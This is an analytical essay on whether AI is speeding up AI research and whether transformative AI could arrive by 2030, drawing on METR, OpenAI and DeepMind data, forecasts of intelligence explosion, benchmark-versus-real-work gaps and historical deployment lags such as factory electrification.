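Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the first one. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For example, a researcher can now build an interactive dashboard in minutes, but may never have thought it worth the day it would take without AI. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value. It could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

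Counting output has a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Suppose that coding was half of an engineer's work and that AI sped up nothing else. If the two halves are weighted equally, as Cotra weighted labour and compute, eight times the code amounts to √8, or about 2.8, times the research labour. Overall progress would then be about 1.4 times as fast. If half the new code is padding, research labour only doubles, and overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast.

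### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has gone furthest in measuring how AI affects its researchers' work. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025.

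Most of these figures measure activity rather than progress. OpenAI warned that the tasks hardest to automate would become the bottlenecks. It also cautioned that it had acquired much more compute over the same period, which would lead to more experiments even without better AI. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents produced. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a human intervened at least once.

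OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up, added results on what agents can do alone. Without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A laboratory that still needs people for inference coding can't speed up without limit, however well agents check training runs.

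OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, converts both answers into a labour uplift of about 1.3. Under Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of experiment compute slows algorithmic progress by 15%, and researchers would have to work about 1.3 times as fast to compensate. The uplift compared with having no AI must be higher, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. But METR measured how much progress had sped up since October 2025, so the uplift over a December 2025 model is close to the right comparison. Tadepalli estimates that an uplift of this size would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

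This question is better than asking people for a speedup multiple because it makes them consider what they would give up. Still, the researchers only imagined making the trade.

OpenAI's November report also tracks progress on the company's own version of the ECI, a measure closer to METR's than lines of code or experiments.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026. Tadepalli finds that the research-automation results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

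A few weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. After Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own.

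Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might have to contribute more every year just to keep progress at its old rate. Things may also have changed between October and late November. But an interview about a successful run of releases is weak evidence, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but changed his mind within weeks. He thinks METR gave too little weight to experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the main cause, but that doesn't show how much experiment compute Anthropic had. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips to test their extra ideas, so experiment compute has probably grown faster than before.

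He calculates that experiment compute at twice its trend level would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI. It would also reduce the labour uplift needed to double the pace of progress from a factor of about 6 to about 3.5, under Greenblatt's formula and the growth rates used above. In his later post, he attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much its experiment compute grew, but whether that growth explains any acceleration in its research matters a lot for extrapolation. An acceleration that came from moving chips from serving customers to research would fade once the company had no more chips to move, whereas better AI could keep adding labour.

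Tadepalli also considers an uplift as high as 7 implausible. Under the same formula, an uplift of 7 would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than lose its AI. It would also mean that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers, assuming that a team's value rises roughly with the square root of its size. He suspects that few Anthropic researchers would agree with either statement. He thinks asking for multiples encourages inflated answers, since someone who happily reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say "1,100% more".

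His other evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. By mid-2026 many observers, including Tadepalli, no longer thought the company could catch up, because they expected the best internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Its Gemini 4 models then caught up on public benchmarks. If progress depended mainly on AI assistance, a laboratory with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. The argument has some force, but a very large supply of computing power could also explain the recovery, and Google DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

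On balance, the evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic is good, and AI probably caused a meaningful part of it. The published evidence can't distinguish a 3x uplift from a 10x one, but even an overall speed-up of 1.4x would make forecasts based on the trend up to 2025 too slow.

### Forecasts based on METR's estimate

The AI Futures Project largely accepted METR's figures. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. They then used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

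| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in labour uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

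They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028, which would require AI to advance from AI research to other fields. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had reached a similar view of AI research from public information. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he gave a more than 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

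The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early. The February date also comes from the small fraction of simulations that had predicted an acceleration this fast. When an observation is that surprising, the model may be wrong, and the matching simulations may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had missed but reached no firm conclusion. Their forecast became slower when they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

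### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

If AI progress doubled in speed this year, its speed might double again next year or level off. An intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI does the research, happens only if each improvement in AI adds more to research than the next improvement requires.

Suppose the first tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency takes a year, and each gain makes the next one take four times as much research effort. If the better AI from each gain raises total effort eightfold, each gain takes half as long as the one before. The second takes six months, the third takes three months and so on, and without some other limit they would all arrive within two years. If the better AI only doubles total effort, the gains take one year, two years, four years and so on. If it raises total effort fourfold, every gain takes a year.

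The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the actual feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means the ratio of the logarithms, each tenfold gain in the example would raise research effort by only 15% to 32%, and the next gain would take at least three times as long. Naam still expects very rapid progress, but thinks keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources because ideas get harder to find.

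In September, about six weeks before METR's report, he also argued that nobody was seeing signs of acceleration. That is now the weakest part of his case. His argument about diminishing returns holds up better, because a one-off doubling doesn't show that the feedback is above break-even, especially if extra experiment compute caused part of the doubling.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three stages to see which ones the new evidence strengthens. In the first stage, higher ECI scores lead to more research labour. If METR's report is taken at face value, two years' worth of ECI progress produced far more labour than he had expected, so he now thinks this stage is much stronger.

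In the second stage, more labour increases total research effort, by an amount that depends on whether experiments hold researchers back. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute limits progress to several times today's pace, and the doubling doesn't test that more moderate view. Gundlach's experiments suggested that many of the best algorithms may appear only at larger scales, in which case AI researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to find them.

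The third stage turns research effort into higher ECI scores. Non-AI factors probably helped in late 2025, and Davidson takes this as a sign that progress was somewhat easier than he had thought. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has even more reason to think that research effort raises scores easily, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. Overall, Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion has become moderately more likely but is far from inevitable.

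In July, METR (2026) considered a longer list of possible bottlenecks, including shortages of data and of compute for running models. It also considered that AI might get better at research, or at finding algorithms, without the gains spreading to other abilities. METR didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain part was how much an increase in capability speeds up algorithmic progress, which is also where Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree most.

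### What result would exclude a runaway before 2030

The most decisive result would come from an experiment on research teams inside a leading AI company. The company would fix each team's compute for experiments, vary the amount of AI labour, and measure the efficiency improvements each team found. If extra labour made almost no difference, algorithmic progress could not far outpace the supply of chips, which is fairly predictable until 2029.

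If the exponent on labour were 0.1 instead of 0.55, a thousandfold increase in labour would only double the speed of algorithmic progress, rather than multiply it by about 45. METR's findings already make an exponent of 0.1 hard to believe, unless something other than AI caused most of the acceleration. For AI labour alone to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.7 with that exponent, the uplift would have to be about 20,000.

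Watching the next few generations of models could give a weaker result. If labour uplift doubled during 2027 while compute stayed on trend, Greenblatt's formula predicts that algorithms would improve 46% faster, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. If Anthropic's pace of algorithmic improvement didn't change despite the doubling, ideas would be getting harder to find at least as fast as AI was adding labour, and the feedback would be at or below break-even.

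That could still change once AI did all the research. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, progress can never be more than ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Automating the last tenth would remove that limit. A sceptic would also need evidence that people will still have to do some necessary part of AI research until 2030, or that compute would limit fully automated research just as much. Based on OpenAI's results, complex coding and planning may be parts that still need people, but the company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

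Ruling out runaway acceleration would not be enough to rule out transformative AI. If progress held steady at twice the old pace, the three years to the end of 2029 would bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. One estimate put the chance of transformative AI arriving by the end of 2029 at 43%, assuming a compute requirement spread evenly over a trillionfold range and tenfold yearly progress in algorithms. That chance rises to 60% if the pace is 1.4 times as fast, and to 86% if it is twice as fast. The starting assumption is crude, but faster progress would also make any other lower bound that depends on the old trend less reliable.

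The evidence that would settle whether AI is speeding up AI research is mostly inside the companies. Experts at a July 2025 workshop, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, disagreed about how likely automated research was to cause a rapid acceleration, but recognised it as a possible source of major strategic surprise. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, so outside researchers can't check whether any of them might last longer.

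## What AI still cannot do

Someone can accept that AI is speeding up AI research and still doubt that it will transform the world by 2030, because today's models may lack an ability that such a change requires. The argument has three premises:

1. Transformative AI needs a certain ability, such as good judgement on open-ended questions.
2. Current AI lacks that ability.
3. AI will take more than three years to gain it.

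Tests can show that today's models lack an ability. Whether transformative AI needs that ability depends partly on how "transformative" is defined. AI that does most jobs has to handle messy work in every industry, while AI that speeds up a few sciences may not. Even if the ability is necessary, transformative AI could still arrive in 2029 if models gain the ability in 2028. The case against arrival in the next few years therefore depends mostly on a prediction that models will continue to lack the ability, which nobody can test today.

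Suppose a sceptic argues that transformative AI won't arrive by the end of 2029 because it needs an ability that AI lacks and won't gain by then. The sceptic is certain that AI lacks the ability, is 90% sure that transformative AI needs it, and would put the chance of arrival by then at 30% if any of these premises were false. To lower their overall estimate to 5%, they have to be about 93% sure that AI won't gain the ability in time. They can't lower it to 1%, because the 10% chance that the ability is unnecessary contributes 3 percentage points on its own.

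Recent forecasts don't justify that much confidence. In January, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would pass 40 hours, but soon found this too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by March, though the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and by November the best models were at about a work week. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an even faster change in the strategy video game Slay the Spire, where within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

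A sceptic can fairly reply that software and games have clear scores, and that the lasting gaps will be elsewhere.

### Judgement without quick feedback

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score each attempt quickly. Running a program or checking a proof can take seconds, but finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take years. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument based on this difference. Even peer review often fails to reveal how much an idea matters, so researchers have to wait to see its effects on the world, and no AI judge or simulated research project can replace that wait.

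Recent progress fits this argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not have accelerated on work that is harder to check.

METR's capability update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers both kinds of work. For tasks with a clear result, METR gets each model's time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to its results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains:

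*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply *p* falls as tasks get longer. In the update, *h* doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. With the original tasks, it doubled about every four months.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis without assuming that the times humans took on the tasks were known exactly. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data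 to check.

METR has no such curve for the judgement tasks, on which models did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year ago it rated models "clearly below the bar". The new rating is hard to reconcile with the METR staff's verdict that no model's design was useful, unless a design can be nearly acceptable and still not worth running. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

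These results are good evidence that AI lacks research judgement today, but poor evidence that it will still lack it in 2029. Models improved noticeably at designing evaluations within a year, and nobody knows how much more they need to improve. In September, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

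People may also hand decisions to AI before it is better at making them. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with an AI agent that researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Many of these decisions had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But if experts defer this readily, AI could come to direct a lot of work without having better judgement than they do, which makes superior judgement look less like a necessary condition for transformative AI.

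### Reliability on messy work

Real jobs rarely come as self-contained tasks with a clear test of success. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the context they needed and use the right tools, and graders judged the results by the standards they expect of people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors and four other models, and none met the standard for an employee.

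Hong and colleagues argue that benchmarks overstate what models can do because designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of what people can do, and can't stop developers from training for the test. Earlier, Anson Ho tried to automate his own job at Epoch AI, and AI failed every task, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

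Other tests of realistic work give different success rates, partly because they used different models. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July that agents completed about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley.

The remaining weakness is also getting harder to identify. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the newest models are "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. They still fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or made-up facts. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several explanations of why agents do much better on some kinds of task than others, and found little or no support for any of them, perhaps because of limits in the data. An unexplained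 weakness may be hard to fix, but nobody can estimate how long a fix will take until they know what the weakness is.

### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam tries to measure how far benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how well their models do real work inside the companies, and estimates the length of task at which each company's models succeed 80% of the time. He then compares this with the 80% time horizon that the same models' ECI scores would imply on METR's chart. By his estimates, the benchmark horizon is 33 times the one based on real work at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

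Faisal gives the real horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark scores imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine hours and six hours. The horizons in the scenario *AI 2027* were further off, at 111 and 114 times the real ones. Naam also compares the same internal data with the best model anywhere on 1 September, which had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, and gets ratios of 133 and 177. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each model with itself.

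The size of the gap depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's agents complete almost half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on real work is probably a little over two hours. That is 15 to 20 times shorter than the work week METR found for the best models. This gap is still large, but it is only about half of Naam's.

One of three objections Naam considers is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. It doesn't measure task length, so converting it to task length adds error. If the index rises 15 points a year while horizons grow tenfold, a five-point error changes the result about twofold. To account for the whole 33-fold gap, the error would have to be about 23 points, or a year and a half of progress, which is hard to believe.

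The index may matter more for Naam's claim that the gap is growing. According to Faisal, the gap has roughly tripled since June. At METR's doubling time, the benchmark horizon would have grown only 2.2-fold between June and October, so the gap should not have tripled even if AI had not improved at real work at all. Part of the increase probably comes from the conversion.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. It hasn't published comparable data, and METR's evidence of a speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. But Fable 5.2, one of the two models at the top of the ECI, also fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's test. If Anthropic has a model that meets that standard, the public can't use it.

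The third reply is that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone to complete, perhaps because the instructions make no sense or a file is missing. Suppose 15% are impossible. A model then has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so (*t*/*h*)^β in METR's formula has to fall from 1/4 to 1/16. If the model's 80% horizon is normally one fifth of its 50% horizon, the measured 80% horizon falls to one twenty-fifth, which is five times too short. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no task would be short enough for the model to reach 80% overall. The adjustment to OpenAI's figure may already allow for some of this. A fair test would compare the model with people attempting the same tasks under the same conditions.

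A fixed share of impossible tasks can't make the gap grow, though. Staff might be widening it by giving better models harder work of the same nominal length.

Ratios of time horizons can also mislead because equal ratios can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Both of Naam's real horizons are in the 2-to-30-minute range. If real work has the same pattern, a slightly better model could raise both to half an hour, and the difficult part of OpenAI's gap would be the 18-fold step from half an hour to nine hours.

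Some of Naam's gap probably survives all these corrections, but it matters for 2029 only if it keeps growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current pace. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would trail the benchmarks by those 18 months, and OpenAI's 80% horizon would grow from 16 minutes to about eight working weeks by the end of 2029. If the real horizon doubled only once a year, it would reach just over two hours by then. Four months of data from one company are too little to show which of these is closer to the truth.

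### Learning on the job

New employees become much more useful over their first six months as they learn how an organisation works and which mistakes to avoid. An AI agent usually relies on notes and documents to retain what it learned earlier, and its underlying model doesn't change until the developer retrains it. An agent that never gets better at a particular job might be a poor replacement for the person who does it, however well it performs on the first day.

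Evidence on this ability is scarcer than on the other two. The closest test is ORGWorld, which simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the agent has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If success on each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week only 16% of the time. But a workday is too short to show whether an agent would improve over several months, and the large differences between models suggest that this weakness can shrink quickly.

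Learning on the job may also be less necessary for AI than for people. An agent could read all of a company's records before it started work. AI companies can also train models on their own staff's work, so a weakness at learning on the job might hold AI back least in AI research.

### From AI research to all other expert work

AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack the abilities that other fields require. Forecasters disagree about how long it would then take to produce top-expert-dominating AI. The AI Futures Project models such AI as another milestone of AI research, so faster research brings it closer. Lifland and colleagues use this reasoning to get from METR's findings at Anthropic to their forecast for top-expert-dominating AI.

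Tadepalli objects that this assumes the point in dispute. People who expect a slow transition usually think other things will delay it, such as the need to collect data outside AI research. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear answers will be a bottleneck, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

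The best argument for a short delay is that a superhuman researcher could invent better ways to learn. A medical student becomes a doctor after reading far less text than a language model trains on, so learning from much less data must be possible. AI research also involves planning, weighing evidence and choosing experiments, and these skills are useful in most professions.

Some of the data AI would need may not exist yet. Few people have recorded how good negotiators or plant managers make decisions, and companies may refuse to share the records they have. Better algorithms also can't make a five-year clinical trial finish sooner.

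How soon AI can master a field depends heavily on whether it can learn from many cases at once or has to learn in sequence. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, two years will remain before 2030. That allows about 700 rounds of trial and correction in a field where results take a day, but only two where they take a year. Ten thousand copies working in parallel could observe ten thousand outcomes in a year, but they would still have had only one chance to correct their approach. If two rounds aren't enough, and no simulation or older record can replace the missing experience, AI can't master that field before 2030.

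That would set a lower bound on how soon AI could match top experts at virtually everything, because even a few slow fields could hold it back. It would not rule out narrower AI transforming the world sooner through a few fields.

### What would turn a gap into a lower bound

A sceptic needs evidence of how quickly a gap is closing, but the apparent rate depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement. A gap of 20 points on a benchmark might therefore represent very different amounts of ability in 2026 and 2028. Measuring the delay between models reaching a given standard on benchmarks and reaching it on real work avoids much of this problem. If that delay grows from 18 months to 30 and then 45, performance on real work is falling further behind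 benchmark performance on any scale that ranks models in the same order.

Past failures alone can't rule out AI closing a capability gap in the next few years. Suppose developers release a new generation of models every six months, which gives about six more before 2030. If five generations have failed to close the gap, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of success after repeated failures, gives a 50% chance that one of the next six will close it. It would take 113 failed generations to bring that chance down to 5%.

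Measuring the rate of progress could provide this evidence much sooner. METR could give each new generation of models a similar evaluation-design task, mix the results with designs by people, and ask staff which they would use without telling them the source. It could then track the share of AI designs that staff chose. If that share rose by one percentage point a generation and the job required 50%, six more generations would still leave it far short. The sceptic would also have to show that developers had tried hard to improve this ability, with plenty of compute and training data. Otherwise a sudden jump like the one in Slay the Spire would remain possible.

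The most useful data on real work would be success rates on a fixed mix of tasks from inside all three leading companies, with people attempting the same tasks for comparison. A company could test learning on the job by keeping an agent in one role for six months and comparing its improvement with a new employee's. Developers could test whether AI research skills carry over to other professions by leaving one profession out of their specialised training and checking whether models still improve at it as they get better at AI research. If several generations of models barely improved at that profession, the case for a data bottleneck would be much stronger.

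METR's ratings for evaluation design are the closest thing to such a series so far. They cover only about a year and have risen over that time.

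## How long deployment takes

Even if AI had every ability by 2028 that it lacks now, companies, hospitals and governments would still have to put it to use. The deployment lag is the time between when an ability exists in a laboratory and when it changes the economy. This lag lasted decades for some past technologies, so a sceptic can accept everything AI companies predict about their models and still argue that the models won't transform the world by the end of 2029.

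### Forty-five years of electric motors

The usual example of slow deployment is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David made famous. Devine (1983) found that steam engines still provided around 80% of the power for driving machinery at the turn of the century. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* gives David's figures for 1900, when electric motors supplied less than 5% of this power and only 3% of homes had electric light. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the electric share at just over 50% in 1919. By 1929, 45 years after the first factory used an electric motor, the share had reached about 78% (Devine, 1983).

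The table shows when AI would reach the same stages if its clock started with ChatGPT in late 2022.

| Year | Electricity's share of factory power | AI at the same speed | AI at five times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | First motors | 2022 | 2022 |
| 1900 | Under 5% | 2038 | Early 2026 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 2057 | Late 2029 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 2067 | Late 2031 |

Productivity growth took just as long to pick up. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour that went into it, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. So even if AI spread five times as fast as electricity, a similar surge would only be starting at the beginning of 2030. Productivity across the whole private economy rose by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year, which is also modest by the standards of transformative AI.

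David and Wright attribute the delay mostly to the old factories. In a steam-powered plant, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners whose plants still worked had little reason to scrap them, so they often added electric motors that turned sections of the old shafting. The big savings came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of production, and change one department without stopping the rest.

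Electricity also had to become cheap, which happened after about 1914 as utilities built large regional power stations. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose by 50% to 70% relative to other prices while investment in new plants was high. David and Wright think the surge came from all these changes together, which makes the 45 years a poor guide to other technologies. An office can start using a new AI model over its existing internet connection, though it may have to reorganise before it gains much.

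### The case for AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will also take decades is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers. He disagrees about timing with people who expect transformative AI soon.

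Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI methods don't change the economy by themselves. Developers have to turn them into products, people have to adopt the products, and organisations have to change how they work. Each step has its own speed limit. They write that their argument would apply even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so it could give a lower bound on the time until transformative AI, which arguments about chips or algorithms can't.

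They then argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance claims, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in practice. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in the tests. Regulators enforce caution in such fields, and companies fear liability. This premise is well supported, but it applies much better to medicine and criminal justice than to marketing or software.

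Outside those fields, the essay's premise is that people and organisations change their habits slowly. By August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which had spread faster than personal computers did. But most used it rarely, and only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it.

These figures allow a rough comparison with electricity. Between 1900 and 1929, the ratio of electric to other power in factories grew by about 16% a year. If the ratio of hours worked with AI to hours worked without it grew at that rate from August 2024, people would use AI in 1% to 7% of their work hours by the end of 2029. To reach half of all hours by then, the ratio would have to grow by 86% to 170% a year, which is four to seven times the speed of electrification on a logarithmic scale. That is fast but not absurd for software, though AI would still be far from doing all the work in the hours when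 people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect developers to need years to build products for complicated work. Like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, they point to self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop. Much of what organisations know exists only in employees' heads, so developers may have to repeat this slow process in every industry. High benchmark scores can obscure this difficulty. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and lawyers' most valuable work has no single right answer. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work supports this argument.

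Their last premise is that automation changes which work is valuable. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to others that machines can't yet do. A large part of the economy would therefore never be automated all at once. Past technologies have followed this pattern, but it will continue only if people keep finding tasks they do better or more cheaply than AI. An AI that could do nearly all work at human cost or less would break the pattern, and forecasters who expect transformative AI by 2030 often have such an AI in mind.

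Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as a median outcome and say they haven't tried to put probabilities on it. So even if all their premises are right, the forecast isn't a lower bound on how long deployment will take.

### What they have added in 2026

At the July conference, Narayanan added the condition that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and said he takes that possibility seriously. He still doubts that such a discontinuity would matter quickly outside the laboratory. Even if a company automated its own research next year, he said, it would not have solved the problems that keep AI out of most workplaces, and solving those will take a couple of decades.

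One of these problems is reliability. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks might always succeed at the same 70%, so a company can hand it those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Both agents would get the same score on most benchmarks. Narayanan's team measured consistency and related qualities separately from accuracy, for models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply over that period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

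In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation that will study these obstacles. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of deployment. They also reported that expert reviewers had unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. But they want to look for ways to reduce the obstacles too. If clinical trials delay new medicines, they want to know whether simulations or different rules could make the trials faster. That is sensible policy, but because governments can change the rules, the time trials take today is a weaker basis for a lower bound on how long deployment will take.

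*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but objects to inferring from this that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. Unlike electric motors, which never helped factory owners redesign their factories, AI can write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and draft the application to the regulator. But it can't make a cautious regulator approve the application, so some delays would shrink much more than others.

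### How slow tasks limit growth

Suppose a company's staff spend half their time designing products and half testing them with customers. AI then learns to do all the design instantly, while testing takes as long as before. The staff can now spend all their time testing and finish twice as many products, but further improvements to the design AI can't raise output beyond that.

In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

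output per worker after ÷ output per worker before = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

With *s* at one half and *k* at 10, output rises 1.8-fold. With *k* at a million, it almost exactly doubles. The table shows the maximum gain if AI does all of its share, and the yearly growth in output per worker if companies take 3 or 20 years to reach that gain.

| Share of work AI does | Maximum output per worker | Yearly growth over 3 years | Yearly growth over 20 years |
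|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 14% | 2% |
| One half | 2 times | 26% | 4% |
| Four fifths | 5 times | 71% | 8% |
| Nine tenths | 10 times | 115% | 12% |

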